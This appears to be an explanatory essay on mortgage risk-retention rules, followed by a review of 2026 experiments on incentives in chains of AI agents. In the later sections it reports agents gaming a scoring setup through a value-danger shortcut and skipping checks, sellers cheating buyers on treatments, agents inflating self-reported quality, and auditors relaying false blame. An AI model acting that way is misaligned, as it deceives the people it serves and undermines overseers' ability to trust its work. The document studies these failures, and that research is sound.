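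The model also fits mortgages only loosely. Zuckerman notes that a mortgage usually goes into only one pool, whereas credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, often appear in several. The model applies to mortgages only if each group consists of similar loans. A seller that knew which loans within a group were bad could choose among them, even under a prescribed graph.

The theorem describes what happens as markets grow very large, so it is hard to say how big a real market would have to be for the result to apply. Arora and colleagues think most of the effects are already significant at sizes in the thousands. But one set of sizes they use as an illustration would require about 3.5 billion groups to have enough bad loans to fill the trap. Other sizes may work in smaller markets. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that historical data may never settle whether the problem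 occurred, because there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades.

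## What happened when sellers had to keep part of the risk

Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of 2010, required regulators to make securitizers keep at least 5% of the credit risk of the loans they sell, a duty known as risk retention. The regulators let sellers choose between keeping an equal slice and keeping a first-loss piece. In the earlier models, an equal slice of 5% was often too small to make screening worthwhile, while a first-loss piece could be enough if it was thick enough not to be wiped out in a slump.

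### What sellers have to keep, and for how long

Six agencies issued the final rule in December 2014. It has applied to securities backed by home loans since December 24, 2015, and to all others since December 24, 2016, according to the Federal Register's *Credit Risk Retention* (2014). The rule makes the sponsor, the company that organizes a deal and transfers the loans to the trust, responsible for keeping part of the risk. In a deal like New Century's, the sponsor would have to keep a stake, but the lender and its brokers would not.

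The current text, in eCFR's *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the sponsor three main choices:

- an equal slice, made up of at least 5% of every tranche
- a first-loss piece worth at least 5% of the market value of all the deal's securities
- a mix that adds up to 5%, such as a 3% slice and a first-loss piece worth 2%.

A first-loss piece makes up a much larger share of a deal's face value than of its market value, because it takes losses first and so sells at a deep discount. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019) found in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* that in commercial mortgage deals, a piece worth 5% of the deal has a face value of about 10%. It can therefore absorb losses of up to about 10% of the pool. That would have covered the 8% loss on the unscreened pool in the earlier table's slump, but not the 17.16%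 loss in Ashcraft and Schuermann's worst projection for the New Century pool.

A stake gives the sponsor no reason to be careful if the sponsor can insure it, so the rule bans hedges that reduce the sponsor's exposure to these specific loans or securities. The sponsor may still hedge against changes in interest rates, or bet against a broad index of securities if this deal makes up no more than 10% of the index and all the sponsor's deals together no more than 20%. It may borrow against the stake only if the lender can also pursue the sponsor's other assets. Otherwise, the sponsor could borrow most of the stake's value and, if the loans went bad, give the lender the worthless stake instead of repaying.

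For home loans, these restrictions last until five years have passed and borrowers have repaid three-quarters of the pool, up to a maximum of seven years. For most other loans, they last until at least two years have passed and about two-thirds of the debt is gone. Both periods are longer than the roughly one-year wait that Hartman-Glaser and colleagues calculated for mortgages, although their contract paid the lender nothing if even one loan defaulted.

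The rule lets the sponsor pass on its stake only to somebody who will check the loans. The sponsor can share the stake with a lender that made at least 20% of the pool, if the lender agrees to buy its part of the stake. In commercial mortgage deals, the sponsor can also sell the whole first-loss piece to one or two outside investors. Each investor must have enough money to bear the losses, examine every loan before the deal closes, and keep the piece for five years.

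### Loans and sellers that the rule exempts

Sponsors do not have to keep any of the risk if every loan in the pool is a "qualified residential mortgage". Congress let regulators define this term, but no more broadly than "qualified mortgage", a category in the federal rules that require lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay. The regulators gave both terms the same definition. The borrowers must also be up to date with their payments when the sponsor assembles the pool, and the company transferring the loans must certify that its controls for identifying qualified loans work. If a loan turns out not to qualify, the sponsor can keep the exemption by buying it back within 90 days.

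Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac satisfy the 5% requirement by guaranteeing their securities, as long as they remain under government control with government financial support. This exemption makes sense because a company that guarantees every payment already bears all the credit risk. But together with the exemption for qualified mortgages, it frees much of the home-loan market, where the crisis began, from the requirement. Partly for this reason, *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) examines commercial mortgages, where exemptions covered about 60% of the market.

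So for home loans, regulators relied mainly on loan standards. This may be a better remedy for low-documentation lending, because the standards apply to the lender, who meets the borrower or at least has the file, whereas the 5% stake applies to a securitizer that may have bought the loan from someone else. But standards can also miss risks. Furfine cites Floros and White, who question why the definition of a qualified residential mortgage ignores credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, although both help predict default. A lender could make an exempt loan to a borrower with a poor score and a small down payment.

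Lending standards can also make loans more expensive and harder to get. A 2017 study by DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, also cited by Furfine, found that the ability-to-repay rule raised interest rates on jumbo home loans by 0.10–0.15 percentage points and eliminated about 15% of the affected market. The study does not show how many of the loans that were never made would have defaulted.

The federal appeals court in Washington created another exemption in February 2018. Regulators had applied the rule to managers of open-market CLOs, which are pools that buy corporate loans mainly from banks unconnected with the manager. An industry association sued, and the court ruled that these managers were not "securitizers", according to Justia's *The Loan Syndications and Trading Assoc. v. SEC* (2018). Shearman & Sterling's *CLO Managers* (2018) explains that the law covers companies that start a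 securitization by selling or transferring assets to it, whereas a CLO manager chooses assets for the pool to buy. The court wrote that the regulators' reading "seems to stretch the statute beyond the natural meaning of what Congress wrote".

The exemption lets the manager of an open-market CLO choose hundreds of loans with other people's money and keep none of the risk. It does not cover managers of "balance-sheet" CLOs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *DC Circuit Holds That Risk Retention Rules Not Applicable*. Benmelech and colleagues found that the banks that arranged such loans before 2008 usually kept large shares of them, which makes the exemption less worrying than it sounds. But the banks did this by choice, and could keep less in the next boom.

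### What sellers kept when they had a choice

Before the rule, some securitizers had more to lose than others, and economists have compared how their loans performed. Demiroglu and James (2012) examined whether loans did better when the lender and the deal's sponsor belonged to the same corporate group. According to Furfine's summary, those loans had better recorded characteristics and also performed better than those characteristics predicted. Such a lender has more reason to care what happens to the sponsor, but the two companies may also share information more freely, so the result could reflect both stronger incentives and better communication.

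Begley and Purnanandam (2017) compared home-loan deals with first-loss pieces of different sizes. Deals with larger pieces had fewer late payments. They measured each piece when the securitizer issued the securities, and the securitizer may have owned less of it a year later.

Commercial mortgages show why that difference matters. Specialist investors usually bought the first-loss piece, called the B-piece. They examined the loans before buying, could ask the sponsor to remove some, and later controlled how the deal handled borrowers in trouble. In the years before the crisis, however, many B-pieces ended up in CDOs, whose investors were in a poor position to examine the original loans. Flynn and colleagues report that Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019) found that senior tranches did worse in deals whose B-piece went into a CDO. These deals still had a first-loss piece, but the investors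 bearing the first losses were no longer the ones who had examined the loans.

All three studies are consistent with two explanations. Keeping a stake may make sellers more careful, or sellers who know their loans are good may keep more of them to persuade investors, since they have less to fear from doing so. Suppose that half of all sellers have sound loans and keep 10%, while the other half have bad loans and keep 2%. Deals with larger stakes will perform better even if the stakes never changed how anyone screened borrowers. Forcing the second group to keep 10% would add to those sellers' losses without necessarily improving their loans. To find out what forcing sellers to keep a stake does, we need to compare loans made before and after the rule.

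### Commercial mortgages before and after the rule

Furfine's study compares private commercial mortgage deals, which had to follow the rule starting December 24, 2016, with deals guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and similar agencies, which did not. It covers 62,155 loans in deals completed between January 2014 and March 2018, 12,836 of them in private deals. If the rule had an effect, private loans should have changed at the end of 2016 in a way that guaranteed loans did not. In the table of averages, the coverage ratio is the property's income divided by the loan payments, so a higher ratio means a safer loan.

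| | Private deals, before → after | Guaranteed deals, before → after | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 4.66% → 4.75% | 3.96% → 3.90% | +0.15 points |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 65.2% → 61.2% | 68.5% → 68.7% | −4.2 points |
| Coverage ratio | 1.81 → 2.01 | 1.65 → 1.55 | +0.29 |

After the rule took effect, private lenders lent less against each property, required more income to cover the payments, and charged higher interest rates. Furfine estimates that rates rose by 0.27 percentage points after controlling for market interest rates, and by 0.37 points after also controlling for the lender, the type and location of the property, the size of the loan and the month it was made.

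The highest estimate, 0.47 percentage points, accounts for lenders' uncertainty about when a loan would enter a deal. For example, based on how quickly sponsors packaged loans in 2015, a private loan made 100 days before the deadline had about a 22% chance of entering a deal after it. On the median private loan of $8.35 million, an extra 0.47 points adds about $39,000 a year to the borrower's interest.

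Sponsors evidently found the rule costly, because they rushed to securitize private loans before the deadline. The median time for a private loan to be included in a deal fell from three and a half months in the first half of 2016 to just over two in the six months before the rule took effect. There was no such rush with guaranteed loans. First-loss pieces in private deals grew from an average of 3.4% of face value in 2004–2007 to 10.3% after the rule.

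However, the two groups of loans were secured by different mixes of property. Apartment buildings secured 87% of the guaranteed loans but only 21% of the private ones. Shops secured 29% of the private loans and none of the guaranteed ones. If lenders became more cautious about lending against shops in 2017, private loans would have become safer and more expensive even without the rule. Furfine therefore repeated the comparison for apartment buildings alone and reports similar results. Among these loans, though, the simple averages suggest a rise in interest rates of only 0.04 points, so most of the estimated increase comes from the statistical controls.

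*Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) studies the same reform and finds that loans became less likely to default and took longer to be securitized. Sponsors also became less likely to shop for ratings by approaching several rating agencies and using the most favorable ratings. Banks affected by the rule expanded their lending more slowly. Loan terms alone would not explain the drop in rating shopping, but risk retention could, because a sponsor that keeps part of a deal gains less from persuading investors to overpay for the rest.

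### Did borrowers pay more or less?

Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, used much the same method on 63,153 loans securitized between 2010 and 2019. They also found lower loan-to-value ratios and higher coverage ratios after the rule. Furfine found that interest rates rose, but Sah and Singh found that rates fell, both in absolute terms and relative to market rates.

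The different starting years could account for this. Furfine's data start in 2014, and the table above implies that private loans cost 0.70 points more than guaranteed ones before the rule and 0.85 points more afterwards. Sah and Singh's data also include 2010 to 2013, when lenders may still have been charging extra for commercial property because of the crisis. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap in those years was 1.30 points and that they had as many loans as 2014 to 2016. The average gap before the rule would then be 1.00 point, and a gap of 0.85 points afterwards would look like a fall of 0.15 instead of a rise of 0.15.

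The end dates also differ. Furfine's data cover only the first 15 months under the rule, when sponsors were still learning how to comply and first-loss buyers had to tie up much more money than before. If complying later became cheaper, lenders could have passed the savings on to borrowers by 2019.

It is also unclear whether the rule should raise or lower interest rates. Keeping part of the risk is expensive, which should raise rates, but larger down payments make loans safer, which should lower them. If the first effect was stronger in 2017 and the second was stronger by 2019, both studies could be right about their own periods. The rule may also have driven some risky borrowers to lenders that do not securitize, which would lower the average rate in private deals even if no borrower got a cheaper loan.

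Both studies found that loans became safer on paper, and this finding is more reliable than either study's result for interest rates. Furfine's estimates of the rise in rates range from 0.15 to 0.47 percentage points depending on the controls, so the cost to borrowers remains uncertain.

### Stricter terms are not the same as better screening

A lender can reduce its risk without learning anything new about the borrower, for example by offering $6.1 million instead of $6.5 million against a $10 million building. Investors can see the loan-to-value ratio for themselves, so they could have insisted on a lower one without a rule requiring sellers to keep part of the risk.

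To test whether lenders had screened loans better, Furfine compared loans with similar interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and coverage ratios. By June 2018, private loans made under the rule were 4.8 percentage points less likely to be in some kind of trouble than expected from the other loans. If lenders had changed only these terms, the difference should have disappeared.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only 4.6% of all the loans had any kind of problem, and in about four-fifths of those cases the borrower was still paying on time and the company collecting the payments had just put the loan on a watchlist. Fewer than 1% of the loans had a more serious problem, and none of the loans made under the rule had been in a deal for more than 18 months. Furfine (2020) nevertheless concludes in the published abstract that the rules made securitized loans safer in both observable and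 unobservable ways. The 2024 study supports this, since it found lower default risk.

As in the earlier models, a seller that keeps a first-loss piece has much more reason to pay for checks than one that keeps a 5% equal slice, as long as losses do not exceed the piece. If the rule worked mainly by making checks worthwhile, loans should also have improved more in deals where the seller kept a first-loss piece.

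Across all property types, Furfine found no relationship between the shape of the retained stake and the terms of the loans. The comparison is rough because it covers only 63 deals and a lender may not know what shape the sponsor will choose. Sponsors also usually sell the first-loss piece to an outside investor, so the lender may have no stake in the deals where the retained stake is strongest. But the result fits the idea that the rule mostly made lenders more cautious about terms, which costs them less than investigating borrowers.

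There is also some evidence that the effect weakens further down the chain. Among apartment loans, the drop in loan-to-value ratios appears only when the deal's sponsor had made the loan itself, not when it had bought the loan from another lender. Furfine's results for other measures and property types do not depend on who made the loan, so this may be a chance finding. But the screening condition would predict this pattern, since only the sponsor has to keep a stake.

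### When every seller keeps the same amount

Requiring every seller to keep the same stake may also hide information, because investors can no longer judge a seller's loans by how much of the risk it chose to keep. Furfine cites a model by Guo and Wu in which a fixed requirement worsens adverse selection for this reason.

Flynn and colleagues examined 206 commercial mortgage deals from January 2017 to September 2018 to see whether sponsors kept more than the required minimum, such as 6% or 7%, to show confidence in their loans. In every deal with available documents, sponsors kept the minimum or a tiny fraction more. Before the crisis, first-loss pieces mostly ranged from 1.5% to 5% of face value, and Furfine found that they were larger in riskier pools. After the rule took effect, nearly all were between 10.0% and 10.6%, with no apparent link to risk.

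Investors may not have lost much information, because sponsors could still choose what form their stake took. Suppose a sponsor knows whether a $100 million pool will lose $2 million or $6 million, but investors do not. The table shows what the sponsor's stake would be worth.

| Pool loses | Value of equal 5% slice | Value of first-loss piece with a face value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $4.9 million | $8 million |
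| $6 million | $4.7 million | $4 million |

A sponsor with the better pool would rather keep the first-loss piece, and one with the worse pool would rather keep the slice. Investors who understand this will pay more for the rest of a deal when the sponsor keeps the first-loss piece. Flynn and colleagues' full model also includes the price investors pay, but it relies on the same difference between the two stakes.

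The data fit this account. Investors accepted yields 0.07–0.10 percentage points lower on deals with a first-loss stake, a small reduction given that the average premium over benchmark rates was 1.3 points. The gap was much larger, at 0.6 to 1 point, for securities rated BBB, which are more exposed to losses if the pool is bad.

Sponsors that choose the first-loss option then sell the piece to an outsider, which weakens this explanation. Flynn and colleagues reply that these buyers know as much about the loans as the sponsor does, so a sponsor with bad loans would get a poor price. But investors may instead be paying for the buyer's work, since this specialist has read the loan files, may have had the worst loans removed, and must bear the first losses for at least five years. If so, the lower yields are evidence that a check by someone with a large stake is valuable, whether or not the sponsor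 is signaling anything.

Flynn and colleagues consider the 5% minimum strict. Of the main type of commercial mortgage pool issued from 2000 to 2016, only the few from 2008 had lost more than 10% of their face value by the end of 2017. They estimate that loans from 2017 and 2018 would have lost between 2.5% and 5.6% if lenders had made them in 2006–2008, compared with about 9% for the loans actually made in 2006–2008. A 10% first-loss piece would therefore probably survive a similar slump, which would avoid Fender and Mitchell's "fair weather" problem.

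Keeping a large stake doesn't protect a firm from a mistake that everyone shares. Willen, one of the economists who attribute the crisis mainly to optimism about house prices, argued in 2014 that financial firms had already kept too much exposure to property, and that this made the crisis worse. If so, a rule requiring them to keep more would have been misguided. His argument applies to the firms' stability, not to how carefully they screen borrowers. A securitizer with a larger stake might screen better and still be more likely to fail when house prices fall everywhere.

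### Changes under discussion in 2026

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a small change to its version of the US rule. The original rule let the bank arranging a corporate loan keep 5% of it so that the manager of an open-market CLO did not have to keep any of the risk. Managers have not had to do so since the 2018 court decision, so the OCC's *Streamlining Regulations Concerning Public Welfare Investments, Open Market Collateralized Loan Obligations* (2026) calls the option irrelevant and would delete it. The proposal would not change the 5% requirement or the exemption for qualified residential mortgages. The option was still in the regulations in mid-June.

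The European Union has a 5% retention rule too, and has been negotiating broader changes. EU law also requires institutional investors to examine a securitization before investing in it. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, wants to make these checks less burdensome, particularly for lower-risk deals. The European Parliament approved its own position on May 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Securitisation Framework*, and negotiations between the two began on June 17.

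Walkers' *EU Securitisation Review* (2026) reports that at their second meeting, on July 7, the negotiators agreed to keep a proposed waiver that would let some partly guaranteed deals go without a retained stake. Subject to a wider agreement on waivers, they also agreed to set the minimum guarantee at 10% for deals that meet the EU's standards for simplicity and transparency and 15% for others. Banks would not be allowed to act as guarantors.

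Under such a waiver, the seller might have no stake, so the guarantor would have the main reason to check the loans. Its ability to check them would depend on how much information the seller had to give it. The negotiators had not yet settled a separate proposal to waive some of the investors' checks, or how to penalize investors that neglect them. If both waivers applied to the same deal, protection against careless lending would depend on the guarantor alone, rather than also on the seller's stake and the buyer's duty to investigate. The negotiators scheduled their next meeting for September 29, and Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, aimed to conclude the talks by the end of 2026.

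## Experiments with chains of AI agents

Making lenders keep a stake works only if they care about what they could lose. Economists could assume this about lenders, but nobody can assume it about AI agents. During 2026, several researchers put agents in situations where they would do worse by being careful or better by cheating, and recorded what the agents did. Researchers studying lending had to infer how well lenders screened borrowers from how the loans performed, whereas an experimenter can set an agent's stake and see directly whether the agent makes the check.

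An agent that delegates work usually sees little of how the work is done. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a main agent writes a brief for each subagent and gets back a condensed report. The main agent can't see the steps in between, so a careless search may look the same as a thorough one. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) predicted that hidden work of this kind would bring moral hazard to markets for AI labor. For example, an agent that charges by the amount of text it produces has a reason to write long answers. The paper contains no data, but later experiments have tested some of its predictions.

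### Paying to find a danger in another agent's case

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether agents will pay for a check that mainly helps someone else. In the basic version of the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, two agents each have a case with several options. Each option has a visible value, and one is secretly unsafe. One agent might have options worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, with the first one unsafe, so it should choose the option worth 8. Only the other agent can find out about the danger. The game then has three steps:

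1. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case and earns 0.35 points, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 points to learn which option is unsafe in the other's case.
2. An agent that paid can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. It earns 0.15 points for choosing the best safe one, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

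An agent deciding whether to pay is much like a mortgage broker deciding whether to call an applicant's employer. If both agents pay and use the warnings, each gets 0.55 points. If neither pays, each gets 0.35. If only one pays, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. A self-interested agent should therefore pay only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will too.

To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant also ran a test in which a script played the other agent. The script always paid, passed on its warning and used any warning it received. Joint success was worth 1 point in total, and Malenfant varied the share of it, α, that went to the agent being tested. With a query cost of k, that agent gets α − k from these rewards if it pays and 0.35 if it doesn't. The 0.15 points for its own final choice are the same either way. It gains by paying only if

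α ≥ 0.35 + k.

This is the screening condition with a benefit of 1 point and a cost of 0.35 + k points, where k is the query cost. When k is 0.10, the agent needs a share of at least 45%. Paying was always worthwhile for the two agents together, because the total cost never exceeded 0.75 points.

### Which models behaved like a self-interested lender

Five large models each made 3,015 decisions in the scripted test, across nine query costs and a range of shares. The table shows how often they paid in that test and in the full game, where both agents were AI models and the query cost was 0.10.

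| Model | Scripted test: paid against its private interest | Scripted test: paid when it gained by paying | Full game: paid | Full game: both agents chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.4% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 90.0% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 99.5% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 26.7% | 0% |

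Three AI models started paying close to the predicted threshold. The share at which they paid half the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Sol and Nemotron never paid when it was against their private interest, which matches the assumption about lenders in the models of lending.

Opus is harder to classify. It paid only 15% of the time when paying would have left it 0.05 points worse off, but about 59% of the time when the loss would have been larger. A self-interested lender would pay less often as the loss grew. Opus's small average error reflects only its behavior near the threshold.

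Fable paid almost regardless of its share. It correctly identified the higher-scoring action every time Malenfant asked, so miscalculation does not explain this. It typically acknowledged that paying would lower its score, and in one case refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". However, the prompt called for a one-line rationale that included a check on safety or format, which may have encouraged answers like this.

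Fable paid much less often in the full game, about a quarter of the time at a query cost of 0.10 and 6% of the time at 0.15. In the scripted test, it could predict that refusing to pay would lead to an unsafe choice. In the full game, the result also depended on the other agent's actions, which may have weakened Fable's reason to pay. Fable also failed to follow the required answer format about half the time, so its score of zero for joint success doesn't measure only its willingness to pay.

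Sol changed in the other direction. A self-interested agent in the full game should keep the local reward once the query cost exceeds 0.15, even if it is certain that the other will pay. Sol still paid 78% of the time at a cost of 0.20 and 70% at 0.30. Above 0.30, the two agents would do better if neither paid, and Sol almost stopped paying at 0.40. This looks more like concern for the joint result than for its own payoff. The scripted test showed the agent its two private payoffs side by side, which may have made it more likely to choose the larger one.

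### From two agents to ten

Malenfant also enlarged the full game to ten agents in a ring, each able to check only the next agent's case. The 0.50-point reward for joint success now required all ten to choose correctly. Opus paid 90.0% of the time with two agents but only 14.7% with ten, while Sol's rate stayed at 96%.

A self-interested agent would have good reason to give up in a large group, because its own check is wasted if any of the other nine fails to pay for one. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 98.8% likely to pay for joining them to be worthwhile. Opus's behavior is consistent with this calculation, although the experiment can't show that Opus reasoned this way.

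Sol's groups had a different problem. Each agent chose correctly 96% of the time, but all ten did so in only 69% of games, close to the 66.5% expected if the agents chose independently. A group can therefore fail often even when nearly every agent makes its check.

### Success without the check

A good record doesn't prove that an agent made its checks. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score, on the full game. Muse's joint success rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for a warning fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the cases GEPA used, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions were to avoid that option, so Muse no longer needed the warning.

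When Malenfant broke this link between value and danger, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, and it fell to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in the same two settings. Rajan and colleagues' mortgage-default model failed similarly when it relied on a pattern that no longer held, although there the lenders had changed their behavior, whereas Malenfant changed the test cases.

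Malenfant then scored Muse's instructions on sets of cases that looked identical but had different hidden dangers, so no shortcut could work on all of them. Malenfant also credited a query only if it improved the result by more than it cost. Muse and Opus then paid for queries and succeeded every time in all three settings. Two smaller models, Gemma 4B and OLMo-7B, also paid over 90% of the time with the original cases, but succeeded in only 26% and 42% of games because they often failed to pass on or use the information they got.

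### Cheating when the prompt sets the objective

Unlike a broker's commission, the points in these games exist only in the prompt, and the model has no use for them. Sol's behavior in the scripted test may show only that it is good at following an instruction to maximize a number. If so, an operator could make the same model more or less careful by changing the instruction.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested different instructions for AI agents in a market where sellers know more than buyers, as a car mechanic usually does. GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers. Each buyer's problem was equally likely to be big or small. A treatment that cost the seller $6 fixed either kind, while one that cost $2 fixed only small problems. Buyers received $10 if the treatment worked, or $1.60 if they stayed out of the market. They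 could not tell what their problem was or which treatment they had received.

Sellers with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, which averaged about $8. Buyers would have lost about $3 on average, and none took part. Sellers prompted to maximize their own payoff planned to cheat in the same way. When prompted to maximize the combined payoff of buyer and seller, they almost stopped cheating. Sellers told to care only about fairness also became mostly honest, though they sometimes gave the expensive treatment to buyers who didn't need it.

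In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but sellers who were not told to consider the buyer kept cheating. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had inconsistent effects. It raised the buyers' total income from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when sellers had to maximize their own payoff. Buyers gave more weight to low prices than to the sellers' incentives, so a bad reputation did little harm to a seller.

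Erlei and Meub also tried a liability rule that made it impossible for sellers to leave a problem unfixed. All buyers then took part, though sellers that hadn't been told to consider the buyer still overcharged. Because sellers had no choice about fixing the problem, the result doesn't show whether the threat of a later penalty would have had the same effect.

Different models may also respond differently to the same rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in an auction designed so that bidders do best by revealing what an item is worth to them. One model did this almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. An incentive that works on one agent in a chain may therefore fail on the next.

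### A market in which agents hire agents

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market with more of the features of a delegation chain. It had 25 agents based on five mostly small, cheap models. Each agent received tasks, such as analyzing data or editing documents, and had to hire another agent to do them. The contractor then gave the work to a temporary worker and chose the worker's model and level of effort. It paid for the worker, so choosing a cheaper model could raise its profit but lower the quality of the work. The hiring agent had to pay at least half the agreed price, and decided whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work.

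Hiring agents recognized excellent work and obvious failures, but they were poor judges of anything in between. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. A contractor that let its work slip from 0.4 to 0.2 would therefore lose little on average. Hiring agents also underpaid for 14% of the work that was good enough. Holding back half the price gives the contractor a stake, but this encourages care only if the hiring agent can tell good work from bad.

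This is a problem for theories that assume accurate checking. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives the best payment contract for an agent that secretly chooses its model and how much text to generate, but its main analysis assumes that checking the work costs nothing. In Diagon, even the decisions needed to arrange and settle a contract were so expensive that single-task contracts were not viable, so Liu and colleagues bundled ten similar tasks into each contract.

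Choosing a good contractor is also hard when agents rate themselves. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) points out that agents can win work by exaggerating their quality scores, so a system that relies on those scores will favor the most dishonest agents. This is a form of adverse selection. The paper also cites an earlier finding that using unverified confidence scores doubled the variation in quality on some tasks.

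Even so, the market did better than a version in which each agent did its own tasks, producing 1.58 times as much value per completed task after subtracting computing costs. Agents also traded repeatedly with the same partners, and those that paid contractors more generously tended to end up richer. Paying well may have earned them a good reputation that brought better work, or being richer may have led them to pay more.

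Liu and colleagues then let agents see which model the others used. Agents traded mostly with others based on their own model, and quality didn't improve. When the market replaced unsuccessful agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell. Agents that expect to leave soon have less reason to protect their reputations, but faster replacement also removes experienced agents. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

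Nobody owned the agents' balances, so no operator gained or lost money. A real operator could study which shortcuts went unnoticed and rewrite its agent's instructions so that the agent took more of them. The experiment could therefore understate how much contractors would exploit poor checking. It could also overstate the problem, because an operator losing money on bad work might pay for better checks.

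### Six agents and an auditor

These experiments are mainly about effort. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) studies what happens to information about a fault after agents notice or miss it. Six agents handled a product in turn, covering raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution and retail. Each saw only the records available to its own company and filed a report. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each case also had a version without a defect, to measure false alarms. GPT-4.1 Mini ran all six agents in one set of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another.

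Arslan told some agents that each was individually responsible for raising concerns, and told others that they all shared the responsibility. Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that sharing responsibility would weaken warnings more as more companies took part. The estimated effects were 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Haiku, both small enough to be due to chance, so the prediction failed.

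This result provides little evidence about longer chains, because every chain had six steps and Arslan varied only whether one, three or six companies ran the chain. Individual responsibility did seem to help agents tell defective cases from sound ones, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Haiku, however many companies there were. But Arslan had not planned this comparison, and for GPT-4.1 Mini the effect depended on the most emphatic wording.

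The more important result, shown in the table, is how often an auditor played by a different model found where the defect had entered. Each agent that raised an alarm could name the step it suspected.

| Agents in the chain | Did any agent name the true origin? | Auditor read full reports | Reports without the suspected origin | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
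| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. The auditor was mostly repeating the agents' mistakes. Deleting only the line that gave the suspected origin raised its accuracy to 45.2%, so the rest of the report often contained enough to find the answer. In Stein's account, information disappears because nobody has a reason to collect it, but here the auditor had useful information and didn't use it. It also relied on the agents' judgments, whereas distant managers in the bank Liberti and Mian studied gave less weight to those of loan officers.

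Deleting the line made the auditor less accurate when an agent had named the right step. On these figures, deletion improves overall accuracy only if the agents miss the true origin more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini's agents missed it in 59.5% of cases, so deletion helped. Haiku's agents missed it in 27%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had the same weakness, and deletion helped them by 8.5 to 39 percentage points when the agents were wrong. When Arslan repeated the experiment with a chain of software vendors, the gains were 48 and 61 points, with no clear loss when the agents were right. The best choice therefore depends on how reliable the agents are and how much the rest of the report reveals.

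The auditor was also poor at filtering out false alarms. When an agent raised an alarm in a case with no defect, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini's agents and 63% with Haiku's. It accused nobody in 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm. Arslan concludes that the auditor relayed the agents' concerns more than it checked them. But accusing nobody was correct in those 7,996 cases, so they don't show whether the auditor would have caught a defect that every agent had missed. Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) that ordinary summaries and stored notes can drop the mark that a claim is unverified, so reports can also become misleading as they pass along a chain.

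Arslan's chains were simpler than real ones. The software passed the same prepared records down the chain regardless of what the agents wrote, so one agent's mistake could not mislead the next. The agents were also small models, chosen partly because they noticed enough defects to study. Of seven other low-cost models that Arslan tried, three never raised an alarm in 300 attempts each.

The companies in the experiment also had nothing to gain from blaming one another. In a real supply chain, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect its agent admits to, so it might prefer an agent that tends to blame the supplier. The agents' conclusions would then be less reliable than in the experiment, and an auditor that repeated them would make more mistakes.

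## Which causes of the lending failure also arise in AI agent chains

No published study appears to have fully compared mortgage securitization with chains of AI agents. Economists and lawyers have applied parts of the same theory to AI agents, and the experiments tested a few of those parts. The parallels drawn here are therefore mostly inferences. The calculations about the laboratory's $60,000 shipment use invented figures.

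### Hidden effort and a small share of the loss

Three operators in the shipment could each pay for a check that makes spoilage less likely. The table applies the screening condition to each operator, assuming it loses only its own fee if the reagents spoil.

| Operator of | Possible check | Cost | Fall in chance of spoilage | Loss it must bear for the check to pay | Loss it bears now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
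| The assistant | Ask the owner how warm the batch can get | $2 | 2 points | $100 | $20 |
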